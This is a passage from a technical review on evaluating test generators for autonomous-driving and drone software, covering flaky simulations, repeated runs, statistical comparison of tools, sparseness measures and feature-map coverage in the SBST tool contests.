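Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each, with a newer version of Transfuser driving, and found 96 of them (44%) flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. Their definition of flaky is looser than the other CARLA study's, because it includes any scenario where the number of violations changes between runs. A scenario where the car crashes once in some runs and twice in others counts as flaky, even though the car fails every time. Comparing the two CARLA studies therefore doesn't show whether the simulator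 has become more or less reliable.

The second study also compared everything the car sensed and did from one simulation to the next. After 12 seconds in CARLA, two recordings of the same scenario were less than 10% similar on average. Small differences can produce a score this low because the measure multiplies together the similarity of every observation and action so far. With 20 observations and 20 actions per second, items that are each 99.5% similar give a total of about 10% after 12 seconds. All 220 scenarios diverged to some extent, 217 of them almost immediately, but 124 still produced the same violations every time. Small differences matter mainly when the car is already close to a violation.

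In their 2025 study of hesitant drone flying, Khatiri and colleagues flew each test nine times and collected about 5,000 flight logs. They analysed the most varied of their six datasets, which had 107 tests and 956 logs. In some tests, the drone passed the obstacles on different sides in different flights.

These flights do not show how common flaky drone tests are, because the search favoured them. It tried to minimise D, the smallest combined distance to the obstacles. It also measured how far the flight paths differed from their average, using V, a dynamic time warping distance that compares the shapes of paths flown at different speeds. If V was more than 65, the search minimised D − V instead. Crossing that threshold lowered a layout's score by more than 65, which made the search much more likely to keep it.

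### Should a tester discard flaky tests?

The 2022 study of test selection discarded its flaky tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed few other remedies. Discarding flaky tests is reasonable when the aim is a clean dataset for training a predictor, but harder to defend when it is to find defects, because a car that crashes in three out of ten simulations of the same test has a problem.

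Amini and colleagues checked whether flaky results come from broken simulations. They chose 40 flaky CARLA tests and watched all ten simulations of each. Only one test showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 tests, the car or the surrounding traffic became unstable; for example, the car suddenly started to spin. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, so most of the flaky tests in this sample were worth investigating. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some simulations and just missed it in others.

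### One simulation, any of three or all of three

If a tester keeps flaky tests, the failure count depends on how many times they simulate each test and how they combine the verdicts. Suppose each of 80 tests fails in half of its simulations. Simulating each test once would give 40 failures on average. With three simulations per test, the average would be 80 × (1 − 0.5³) = 70 if one failed simulation is enough to count the test as a failure, and 80 × 0.5³ = 10 if all three must fail.

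| How often the test really fails | One simulation | Any of three | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

When each test is run three times, counting it as a failure if any run fails suits a tester who wants to miss as few failures as possible. Requiring all three runs to fail suits a developer who needs a failure that will reappear while debugging. For comparing tools, requiring two of the three to fail is a sensible compromise, because it mostly removes rare failures and keeps frequent ones.

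The effect can be as large in practice. For lane keeping in the BeamNG town, Amini and colleagues found 240 failures when they simulated each of 1,000 tests once, and 669 when they simulated each test ten times and counted those that failed at least once. The number of tests that passed in some simulations and failed in others was also 669. These are probably the same tests, in which case no test failed all ten times, and counting only tests that failed every time would have given zero failures.

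The paper presents such results as evidence that repeating tests finds many more failures, "ranging from 12 to 888". These numbers are the totals found with ten simulations per test, not the increases over running each test once. Repeating the tests also took ten times as many simulations. A tester could have used the same 10,000 simulations to run 10,000 different tests once each and expected about 2,400 lane failures. Repeating a test shows how reliably a failure recurs, but finding new failures this way takes more simulations.

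The counts for CARLA's autopilot warrant particular caution. In ten simulations, 611 tests failed the lane requirement at least once, but only 60 tests gave mixed verdicts. About 550 tests should therefore have failed every time, yet only 203 failed in single simulations.

Testers can save simulations by repeating only the tests whose scores are likely to vary. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict this from a single simulation of each test. Their procedure stopped repeating a test once a classifier labelled it stable, and needed 3,600 to 4,400 simulations instead of the 10,000 required to run every test ten times. Its best scores were slightly less extreme than those from the full 10,000. Testers probably have to retrain the classifiers for each combination of simulator and driving software, because the causes of the variation differ.

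### Failures that disappear on replay

A search that keeps its best single simulations will overstate how many failures it has found. Suppose a tool tries 100 obstacle layouts, and the drone's average clearance is 1.8 metres in every one. If the clearance varies between flights with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, about 16 layouts will fall below the 1.5-metre limit in their first flight. The tool saves these 16 as failures because of one bad flight each, but all of them pass when clearance is averaged over many new flights.

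The same thing happens to a count of crashes. If 20 of 1,000 tests always fail, 200 fail one time in ten, and the rest never fail, simulating each test once gives about 40 failures. Replaying those 40 tests gives only about 22 failures, from the 20 tests that always fail and about two of the other 20.

Guiding a search with feedback makes the problem worse, because the search moves towards the boundary between passing and failing, where verdicts vary most, and then builds new tests from the ones that happened to score well. More than half of the evaluated failures found by the winner of the 2025 drone contests did not recur on replay.

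An evaluator can correct for this by replaying the saved failures and reporting both the original count and the number confirmed. The replays must be new simulations, because the "any of three" rule would confirm every saved failure if the original run counted as one of the three. Replaying WOGAN's 31 failures from a two-hour run five times each would take about 54 minutes at 21 seconds per road.

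Replaying a failed test in the same simulator cannot show that the simulator itself caused the failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes digital siblings, a method that generates tests on two simulators and treats matching results as more reliable. But a tester who keeps only the matching results will lose any real failure that just one of the simulators can reproduce.

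Researchers disagree somewhat about whether flaky tests also distort comparisons between tools. Amini and colleagues argue that repeated runs already account for the variation, so relative results hold even if the absolute counts do not. Osikowicz and colleagues warn that flaky scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions about which approach is better. The warning seems justified when more of one tool's failures come from borderline tests. Suppose random sampling finds 10 failures and 9 recur on replay, while a search finds 30 and 15 recur. The search then finds about 1.7 times as many failures as random sampling, rather than 3 times as many. Running both tools more times would not correct this bias, because it is present in every run.

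Before the main experiment, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend simulating at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per simulation. This is enough to notice a serious problem. If 10% of scenarios are visibly flaky, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one, but if only 1% are, the chance falls to about one in four.

### Comparing two tools

Each tool needs several runs with different seeds, under the same budget and on the same kind of computer. The unit of comparison is the run, so a search that simulates 300 roads in one run provides one failure count. Each road depends on the results of earlier ones, so the 300 verdicts are not independent.

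The tools compared should include random sampling, with the same encoding and validity rules as the search. Without it, a high failure count may only mean that the driving software is easy to break. The repeated reinforcement-learning experiment showed that random sampling and the search have to run under the same conditions.

Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand wrote the standard advice on analysing the results. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises it as running enough repetitions, using the Mann–Whitney U test, reporting an effect size and correcting for multiple comparisons. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the counts, so it does not assume that they follow a bell curve. Failure counts often do not follow one, as GABExploit's wide variation shows.

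Suppose two tools have five runs each, with these invented failure counts:

- **Tool A:** 14, 19, 21, 25, 62
- **Tool B:** 9, 12, 18, 20, 23

Tool A's mean is 28.2, 72% higher than tool B's 16.4. The medians are much closer, at 21 and 18, because one exceptional run raises A's mean. Without it, A's mean would be 19.8.

The Vargha–Delaney effect size (Â₁₂) is the probability that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B, with ties counting as half. Five runs of each give 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. A's run with 14 failures beats two of B's runs, the one with 19 beats three, the one with 21 beats four, and the last two beat all five. A therefore wins 19 pairs, so Â₁₂ = 19/25 = 0.76. A value of 0.5 means no difference. *We're Not Gonna Break It! Consistency-Preserving Operators for Efficient Product Line Configuration* (2022) gives the usual labels of about 0.56 for a small effect,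 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 or more for a large one.

The exceptional run has limited influence on Â₁₂, which would still be 0.76 if that run had found 26 failures instead of 62. This makes the measure robust, but it also means that Â₁₂ doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so the evaluator should show all the counts or at least their median and spread.

The effect counts as large, but the evidence for it is weak. The Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.22, so two equally good tools would produce an order at least this lopsided in 22% of such experiments. A may really be better, but the five runs do not establish it.

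### How many runs are enough

With few runs, only a very large advantage is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The table shows the smallest observed effect size that is significant in a two-sided test without ties, and how long the experiment takes if each run lasts three hours.

| Runs per tool | Smallest significant Â₁₂ | Computing time for two tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 30 hours |
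| 10 | 0.77 | 60 hours |
| 20 | 0.68 | 120 hours |
| 30 | 0.65 | 180 hours |

With very many runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The effect size then shows whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Comparing many tools raises the requirements further. Six tools form 15 pairs, and if all the tools were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 54% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/15 = 0.0033. With five runs per tool, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079, so no pair could pass even if every run of one tool beat every run of the other. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, but it would not help here because the smallest p-value must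 still meet the 0.0033 limit.

The 2022 road contest ran each of six tools ten times with each of two agents. Those 120 runs would take up to 360 hours if the simulator ran in real time. Thirty runs instead of ten would have taken up to 45 days on one computer. The contest for Java test generators in the same year also used ten repetitions, but with budgets of 30 and 120 seconds, on 65 pieces of code. Its organisers tested the differences for significance and applied Holm's correction.

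The report on the road contest gives no significance tests. With BeamNG.AI driving, AmbieGen beat WOGAN by an average score of 0.544 to 0.514, but the averages alone don't show whether another ten runs would have given the same order. The gap between AmbieGen and EvoMBT, which scored 0.216, is much less likely to be due to chance. A researcher comparing only one new tool with random sampling has a single pair to test, and can run each 20 times in a third of the contest's computing time.

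## Sparseness, or how far apart the failures lie

A tool with 30 confirmed failures may have found 30 different problems or the same sharp bend 30 times. The organisers of the 2021 road contest tried to distinguish the two with sparseness, a score meant to rise as the failing roads differ more. They cut out the piece of road around each failure, measured the distance between every two pieces, and combined the distances into one number. Other researchers use the same word for different ways of combining the distances, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two tools.

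### The 60 metres around a failure

Two long roads can share the bend that makes the car leave its lane and differ everywhere else, so comparing whole roads would make one failure look like two. Panichella and colleagues therefore kept only 60 metres of each failing road, 30 before the point where the car left its lane and 30 after. The first half covers what the car had just been doing, such as accelerating or turning, and the second covers the road along which the driving agent had already planned its path.

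A short segment is easy to compare but can leave out the cause of the failure. At 70 km/h, a 30-metre segment covers only about 1.5 seconds of driving. Suppose a car fails in identical bends on two roads, once because it gained too much speed on a long straight, and once because another bend 40 metres earlier had unsettled it. If the last 30 metres before the bend are the same on both roads, the two segments count as the same failure, although a developer might have to repair two different faults.

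### The edit distance between two roads

The contest compared segments with a weighted version of the Levenshtein distance, which was designed for text. The plain version is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For roads, the sequence can be a list of the angles by which the road turns from one short stretch to the next. A bend then gives the same angles whether the road runs north or east.

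Suppose each segment has six angles, in degrees, with left turns positive:

- **Road A:** 0, 20, −20, 20, −20, 0
- **Road B:** 0, 0, 20, −20, 20, −20

Roads A and B have the same series of bends, but on road B it starts one stretch later. Comparing them position by position gives five differences. The edit distance is only 2, because inserting a 0 at the start of road A and deleting the 0 at its end gives road B. This tolerance for shifts is useful because a car rarely leaves its lane at exactly the same point in a bend, so two segments cut around the same kind of failure will often be slightly offset.

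The plain distance works poorly for roads because it counts replacing 20 degrees with 21 as much as replacing it with 60. If every angle on one road were a degree larger than on the other, the six-angle segments would be 6 apart, the greatest distance possible. A weighted distance solves this by giving each operation its own weight. For example, a substitution could count as the difference in degrees divided by 40, and an insertion or deletion as 1. The two nearly identical roads would then be 0.15 apart.

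*Fast Subtrajectory Similarity Search in Road Networks under Weighted Edit Distance Constraints* (2020) gives the general calculation. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i entries of sequence a into the first j entries of sequence b. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of

- D(i − 1, j − 1) + the cost of substituting bⱼ for aᵢ
- D(i − 1, j) + the cost of deleting aᵢ
- D(i, j − 1) + the cost of inserting bⱼ

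A program fills in a table of these values, starting with the shortest beginnings of the sequences and ending with the full sequences. For two segments of 60 entries each, this takes 3,600 steps, which take negligible time compared with one simulation.

The contest took its distance measure from DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar roads on which the system behaves differently. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, apply the edits to angles and points sampled along the middle of the road. Neither they nor the contest organisers state the weights in their papers. Different weights give different distances, so anyone who wants scores comparable with those of 2021 should use the contest's open-source code rather than rewrite it.

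### Three ways to combine the distances

For a set S of failures, the 2021 contest defined sparseness as

sparseness = (1/|S|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ dist(i, j)

For each failure i, the formula finds the failure j that is farthest away, then averages these largest distances over the whole set.

Sparseness has almost the opposite meaning in novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that rewards candidates for being new rather than for getting closer to a goal. In this method, sparseness is a candidate's mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, so a candidate with nothing similar nearby scores high. Averaging these values over all failures gives a score for the whole set.

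DeepJanus defines sparseness as in novelty search, with k = 1. It measures how far a new pair of roads is from the closest pair already in the archive of results, and rewards larger distances. Riccio and Tonella added this reward because early versions of the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the boundary between good and bad driving. The contest used DeepJanus's distance but measured it to the farthest neighbour instead of the nearest.

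The third option is the mean distance over all pairs of failures. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) uses it for failures in which a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, hits a pedestrian. The failures from a genetic algorithm were more varied by this measure than those from random testing.

Placing the failures on a line shows how the three differ. Each number below is a failure's position, and the distance between two failures is the difference between their positions.

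| Positions of the failures | Farthest distance (2021 contest) | Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Mean over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| fifty copies at 0, fifty at 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.05 |
| 99 copies at 0, one at 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0, 5 and 10 | 8.33 | 5 | 6.67 |

The contest's organisers introduced their measure to discourage repeated failures, but it gives the same score to two different failures as to fifty copies of each. Even 99 copies of one failure get the full score if the tool also finds a single failure far from them.

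The last row shows a different problem. When a tool that has found failures at 0 and 10 finds a new kind at 5, its score falls from 10 to 8.33, even though it has found more kinds of failure. The other two measures fall even further. An average drops whenever a new value is below it, so leaving out some failures could raise a tool's score.

*Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, a 2022 plan for a study, lists both properties among those a good measure should have. Adding a road should never lower a set's diversity, and adding a copy should not change it. The paper notes that averages guarantee neither property. The contest's measure stays the same if a tool copies every failure equally often, but not if it copies only some. Adding 50 copies of the failure at 5 to the set in the last row lowers the score to 5.2, while adding 50 copies of the one at 0 raises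 it to 9.9.

The nearest-neighbour version depends on k, so a reported value can't be interpreted unless the paper states k. For two identical failures at 0 and another two at 10, sparseness is 0 when k = 1 but 6.67 when k = 3. When k covers all the other failures, as k = 3 does here, the result is the same as the mean distance over all pairs.

Replacing the mean with the median, as in the experiment with WOGAN, makes the measure unreliable when failures form tight groups. With 54 copies at one end of the line and 46 at the other, the median distance between pairs is 10, but with 56 and 44 it is 0.

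### Sparseness depends on the number of failures

Tools usually find different numbers of failures, and this alone can change their scores. Suppose a generator's failures fall at random anywhere between 0 and 10 on the line. The generator is equally varied however long it runs, but the expected scores are:

| Failures found | Farthest distance | Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Mean over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
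| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

As the number of failures grows, the contest's measure rises because each failure is more likely to have another very far away. The nearest-neighbour distance falls because the failures lie closer together on the line. Only the mean distance over all pairs stays the same.

A tool that finds more failures will therefore tend to get a better farthest-distance score, even if its failures are no more varied, so the score and the failure count are not independent evidence. An evaluator can remove this effect by drawing the same number of failures at random from each tool's results, calculating the score, and averaging over many draws.

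A run with one failure has a sparseness of 0 because that failure's farthest neighbour is itself, and a run with no failures has no score because the formula would divide by zero.

### The results of the 2021 contest

The organisers ran each of the five tools five times in the five-hour setup, which had no speed limit and a tolerance of 0.95. They ran each tool ten times in the two-hour setup, which had a speed limit of 70 km/h and a tolerance of 0.85. All runs used the same desktop PC, with BeamNG.AI as the driver.

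Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) later analysed the contest's data in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* and found that runs with fewer than two failures had no sparseness figure, so some tools' scores are based on very few runs. In the table, the numbers of runs for Frenetic and GABExploit, and for Swat in the five-hour setup, are inferred from the statistical tests in their paper.

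| Tool | Valid tests per run (5 h; 2 h) | Failures per run | Runs with a sparseness figure (5 h; 2 h) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenetic | 369; 134 | many, with little variation | 5 of 5; 10 of 10 | highest in both setups |
| GABExploit | 358; 136 | many on average, but from none to over 120 | 4 of 5; 8 of 10 | low in both |
| GABExplore | 340; 116 | very few | 3 of 5; about 3 of 10 | low in 2 h, about twice as high in 5 h |
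| Deeper | 391; 153 | very few | 3 of 5; at most 7 of 10 | low in both |
| Swat | 389; 144 | very few | 4 of 5; about 3 of 10 | high |

Frenetic and GABExploit found at least ten times as many failures as the other tools in both setups. The others averaged fewer than two failures in two hours and about three or fewer in five hours. Deeper simulated the most valid roads in both setups but found almost no failures, so the number of valid tests does not explain the difference.

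Frenetic's result is the most convincing because several measures support it. Frenetic found many failures and had the highest sparseness, with a score for every run. It also found the most failures in which the car entered the opposite lane, which the other tools missed entirely in several runs. Finding many failures probably raised its sparseness, but GABExploit also found many and still scored low. In the two-hour setup, Frenetic had the higher sparseness in 70 of the 80 possible pairings of its runs with GABExploit's.

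Copies barely lower a tool's score on the contest's measure as long as a few failures are far apart. GABExploit found dozens of failures and still scored low, so even its most different failures were fairly similar. This fits a search that keeps evolving the population in which it found its first failure.

Swat's high sparseness is consistent with random generation, which does not steer new roads towards earlier failures. In the five-hour setup, all four of its scored runs had higher sparseness than any scored run of GABExploit, even though Swat found only a few failures per run and the measure favours large sets.

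But in the two-hour setup, only about three of Swat's ten runs had a score. If three runs scored 20 and the other seven had no score because they found at most one failure, the average would be 20 over the scored runs but 6 if the unscored runs counted as zero. Evaluators should report the number of scored runs next to the average.

The organisers expected GABExplore to improve with more time because it is designed to promote different roads. Its sparseness did double in the five-hour setup, but this is weak evidence that the design worked. There were only about three runs in each setup, and the speed limit and tolerance changed along with the time budget. More failures can also raise sparseness without any change in the generator. On the line with random failures, going from two failures to four raises the expected score from 3.3 to 5.3.

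### More failures, but less spread out

Moghadam and colleagues used the same formula to compare four new versions of Deeper with the contest's published results. One version forms each new population from parents and children together, so a good road can survive for many generations. In the five-hour setup, it found at least twice as many failures as GABExploit's best run, and it would rank first by number of failures. But Frenetic would rank first by sparseness, since even its lowest sparseness was higher than the new version's highest.

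The failure counts are not entirely comparable. Deeper drew its starting population from a pool of roads, a tenth of which came from an earlier five-hour search that was not counted in its budget. The new versions also ran on a different computer from the one used in the contest.

Moghadam and colleagues describe the new tool's diversity as comparable to GABExploit's because a statistical test found no significant difference. But the test compared only five runs of one tool with four of the other, so the tools may still differ in diversity.

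The contest's measure is even less suitable when there are many more failures. Blattner and colleagues report that Frenilla, their neural-network generator, produced about 509 failures in two hours of simulated driving. They read Frenetic's average in the contest as 20 to 25. The budgets differ, because the contest's two hours also included choosing roads and starting simulations. More importantly, most of Frenilla's roads were close copies of roads it had learned from. If those copies came from a few very different originals, their farthest-distance score would be high even though their nearest-neighbour score would be close to zero.

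### Why later contests replaced it

In their slides on the 2021 results, the organisers proposed evaluating tools with maps of interpretable features instead of sparseness (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021, *Search-Based Software Testing Tool Competition 2021*, under the heading "Towards Interpretable Failures"). A developer cannot tell from a sparseness of 15 which kinds of road made the car fail or which kinds the tool never reached.

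The contest switched to such maps in 2022 because, according to *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, distance metrics are "inadequate to capture driving agents' behavior". The organisers kept the 60-metre segment and calculated the features of each failure from it. The 2026 contest has no measure of diversity. *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition* lists only how early the failures come and how long the tools take.

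The objection about behaviour is a sound criticism of comparing road shapes, since two nearly identical roads had very different outcomes in the earlier example. It doesn't apply to sparseness itself, because an evaluator could use any of the three formulas with distances between steering records. But even with a better distance, the contest's formula would still give full marks to 99 copies and one outlier.

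Later evidence is also more favourable to road distances than the organisers were. The completed version of *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, published in June 2026, compared 53 measures on more than 97,000 roads driven by two agents. Sets of roads with more varied shapes produced more varied driving. A feature map had the strongest correlation with driving behaviour, at 0.95. The two best ways of combining distances were adding them and a method called distance entropy.

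For sets of equal size, the sum of the distances ranks tools exactly as the mean over all pairs does, because the sum is the mean multiplied by a fixed number. For sets of different sizes, the sum mostly reflects how many failures there are. Duplicates can also raise the sum, although the 2022 plan for the study describes it as unaffected by them. For example, adding a second failure at 0 to the set {0, 10} raises the sum from 10 to 20.

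Distance entropy links all the failures with the shortest possible network (a minimum spanning tree) and measures how evenly the network's length is divided among its links. Failures at 0 and 10 need one link, which gives an entropy of 0. Copies add only links of zero length, so fifty copies at each end also score 0. Failures at 0, 5 and 10 need two equal links, which gives 1 bit. The measure therefore passes both tests that the averages fail in these examples. Its weakness is that it ignores scale, so failures at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 also score 1 bit.

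The study supports using road distances to choose a varied set of tests, but it gives weaker support for using them to score failures. Its sets included roads on which the car passed as well as roads on which it failed, and failures can share a cause even when the driving varies. The researchers also planned in 2022 to combine the differences in driving with an entropy method, which may have favoured distance entropy.

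### When sparseness is still useful

The nearest-neighbour version works well inside a search, for deciding whether a new failure is different enough to keep. DeepJanus adds a new pair of roads to its archive if it is more than a set distance (35 in the driving experiments) from the closest pair already there. Otherwise the new pair competes with that closest pair, and only one stays. The threshold determines how many near-duplicates the archive can hold, and the method doesn't require choosing features.

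The 2026 drone contest still uses the nearest-neighbour distance for scoring, with k = 1 and flights instead of roads, so it compares each flight path with the most similar other path. The evaluation of the new versions of Deeper and earlier work on DeepHyperion use the farthest distance. The farthest distance remains the right choice for comparing a new tool with the 2021 results, if the setup and the distance code are the same.

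Sparseness also suits an evaluator who has a sensible distance but no agreed list of features, or too few failures to fill a map. A distance measures how different two failures are, whereas a map counts failures in two different cells as two, however similar they are.

For a new comparison, an evaluator can first merge all failures that are closer together than a chosen threshold and report how many remain. On the line, a threshold of 1 leaves 2 failures from fifty copies at each end, and 3 from failures at 0, 5 and 10. The evaluator can then measure how far apart the remaining failures are by taking the mean distance over all pairs, using random samples of the same size for each tool. The threshold affects both numbers, so the evaluator should set it before looking at the results and check whether halving or doubling it changes the ranking of the tools.

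## Feature maps and coverage of different failures

A feature map is a grid that sorts failures by properties a developer can understand, such as how sharply the road bends or how much the car steers. The evaluator counts the cells that contain at least one failure. Copies of a failure fall in the same cell, so they don't raise the count, and a new failure can never lower it. Averages of distances have neither property. The count still depends on the choice of features and the cell size. In 2023, the road contest's cells were so small that counting the filled ones came close to counting failures.

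### Two features of the road and two of the driving

The organisers took their features from DeepHyperion, the illumination search described earlier, and calculated them for the same 60-metre segments as before.

| Feature | Describes | Calculation | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction coverage | road | number of 10-degree compass sectors, out of 36, in which the road points | 2022, 2023 |
| Maximum curvature | road | 1 divided by the radius of the tightest bend | 2023 |
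| Steering spread | driving | standard deviation of the steering angles | 2022, 2023 |
| Mean lateral position | driving | average distance between the car's centre and the lane's centre | 2023 |

In Peltomäki and Porres's terms, the road features measure input diversity, which depends only on the tests, and the driving features measure behavioural diversity, which also depends on what the system does.

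For example, a road segment runs north for 30 metres, bends right for 15 metres with a radius of 20 metres, and then continues straight. The bend turns the road by 15/20 = 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees. The road's heading covers five sectors, so its direction coverage is 5. Its maximum curvature is 1/20 = 0.05.

Steering spread does not depend on the order of the steering angles. The standard deviation is 50 if the angle is 0 for the first half of the segment and 100 for the rest, and it is also 50 if the angle alternates between 0 and 100 at every reading. A car that takes one long turn can therefore fall in the same interval as a car that jerks the wheel back and forth, although a developer would look for different faults in each case.

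### Placing failures in cells

The contests cut the range of each feature into ten intervals. Two features gave 10 × 10 = 100 cells in 2022, and four gave 10⁴ = 10,000 in 2023. With the formula that Zohdinasab and colleagues use for DeepHyperion's final maps, a failure with feature value x goes into interval

⌊10 × (x − min)/(max − min)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and the intervals run from 0 to 9. The largest value gives 10, so it has to join the last interval.

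Suppose direction coverage ranges from 2 to 18 and steering spread from 0 to 450. These three failures fill two cells:

| Direction coverage | Steering spread | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | (3, 2) |
| 8 | 130 | (3, 2) |
| 8 | 140 | (3, 3) |

The failures with spreads of 130 and 140 are the most alike, but a grid boundary happens to fall between them. Any grid can separate similar failures in this way, and adding features adds more boundaries.

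The number of filled cells also depends on the ends of the range, which in the DeepHyperion experiments are the smallest and largest values from all runs of all tools. If another tool finds one failure with a steering spread of 900, each interval becomes twice as wide, and the three failures above all fall into one cell. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ranges before the experiment.

### A score that depends on the rivals

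Many cells can never contain a failure. A bend with a radius of 15 metres turns the road by 38 degrees within 10 metres, so a segment with such a bend cannot point in only one direction. Dividing the filled cells by 10,000 would make every tool look poor. The contests divided by the cells that had turned out to be reachable. For run i of a tool, Biagiola and colleagues define

relative coverage = |Cᵢ|/|C_A|

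where Cᵢ is the set of cells that the tool filled in that run, and C_A is the set of cells that any tool filled in any run on the same driving agent. A tool's score is the average over its runs.

A tool that fills 12 cells per run scores 0.30 if all the tools together fill 40. If another team's tool then fills 20 new cells, the first tool's score drops to 12/60 = 0.20, although it has found the same failures. On a single agent, the scores of all the earlier entrants fall by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The order can change once the organisers add up the scores for two agents or combine coverage with other measures.

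C_A also includes the cells filled by a tool's own runs. If a tool is evaluated alone and fills the same ten cells in each of ten runs, it scores 1. If it fills ten new cells in each run, it scores only 0.1, despite finding ten times as many kinds of failure in total. Relative coverage is therefore comparable only within one experiment. Evaluators should also publish the number of cells filled per run and over all runs, which other researchers can compare with their own results on the same grid.

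### The 2022 contest and its weighted score

In 2022, coverage made up only part of the score:

score = 0.6 × coverage + 0.2 × speed of generation + 0.2 × share of valid roads

*SBST Tool Competition 2022* lists the three terms after weighting, so the coverage figures below are its diversity figures divided by 0.6. All are averages over ten runs.

| Tool | Coverage, BeamNG.AI | Score, BeamNG.AI | Coverage, Dave-2 | Score, Dave-2 |
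|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 0.58 | 0.544 | 0.23 | 0.333 |
| WOGAN | 0.46 | 0.514 | 0.05 | 0.262 |
| FreneticV | 0.41 | 0.447 | 0.17 | 0.302 |
| AdaFrenetic | 0.24 | 0.183 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| GenRL | 0.06 | 0.237 | 0.02 | 0.211 |
| EvoMBT | 0.03 | 0.216 | 0.00 | 0.200 |

AmbieGen won with the highest coverage on both agents. For BeamNG.AI, the map worked as its designers wanted, since a plain failure count would have put WOGAN far ahead. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) reports an average of 330.3 failures for WOGAN and 90.4 for AmbieGen. WOGAN found 3.7 times as many failures but filled fewer cells, so it had 4.6 times as many failures per filled cell.

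The other two terms made the score less useful overall. On Dave-2, EvoMBT had zero coverage but scored 0.200 because all of its roughly 22 roads per run were valid. AdaFrenetic caused some failures but scored 0.044 because most of its roads were invalid. On BeamNG.AI, AdaFrenetic covered about nine times as many cells as EvoMBT but still scored lower.

A program that submitted only straight roads as fast as possible would have caused no failures, but it would have earned the full 0.2 for validity and could have earned nearly 0.2 for speed. That total of almost 0.4 would have beaten AmbieGen's winning score on Dave-2.

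The speed term in a tool's score also depended on the other tools, because the organisers scaled it between the slowest and the fastest run of any tool. WOGAN was so fast that the differences between the others almost disappeared. EvoMBT took about 117 seconds to generate a road and AdaFrenetic about 5, but this changed their scores by only 0.001 relative to each other. WOGAN received 0.148 for speed, which lifted it to second place overall, ahead of FreneticV, although FreneticV had higher total coverage across the two agents (0.58 to 0.51).

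Peltomäki and colleagues did not consider the validity term particularly important, because the 2022 contest software includes a fast validity check that a tool can run on its own roads before submitting them. WOGAN did not run this check. With a perfect validity score and no other change, it would have scored 0.624 for BeamNG.AI and 0.376 for Dave-2, enough to win on both agents. The check would have taken some time, but WOGAN's lead in speed was large enough to make up for it.

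### The 2023 contest and its swapped columns

In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues dropped speed and validity and ranked the tools only by relative coverage, summed over the two agents. Each tool ran six times on BeamNG.AI and five times on Dave-2, with three hours of real time per run. CRAG won with 0.222, followed by RIGAA with 0.151, WOGAN with 0.070, EvoMBT with 0.062, RoadSign with 0.040 and Spirale with 0.006.

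The coverage figures for the individual agents contain an error. The check below is a recalculation from the published averages, not a correction by the organisers. It divides each tool's average number of failures on Dave-2 by 71:

| Tool | Failures per run, Dave-2 | Failures ÷ 71 | Published column headed BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Published column headed Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
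| CRAG | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 43.3 | 0.138 |
| RIGAA | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 30.3 | 0.091 |
| RoadSign | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 1.8 | 0.006 |
| EvoMBT | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 13.5 | 0.043 |
| WOGAN | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 22.8 | 0.064 |
| Spirale | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.003 |

All six results match the column headed BeamNG.AI to three decimal places, and 71 is the only whole number that produces this match. The two column headings are evidently swapped. The organisers' plot supports this, since its coverage axis for Dave-2 is labelled only up to 0.10, too low for an average of 0.138.

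The final scores are sums, so the swap does not affect the ranking, but it does affect the explanation for WOGAN's third place. WOGAN's points came from BeamNG.AI, and it found only two failures in five runs on Dave-2. Biagiola and colleagues nevertheless attribute its rank mainly to good performance on Dave-2.

The map added little to the failure count. The six tools found 73 failures on Dave-2 across all their runs, and the match implies that these failures filled about 71 cells. Almost every failure had its own cell, so coverage was roughly the failure count divided by a constant.

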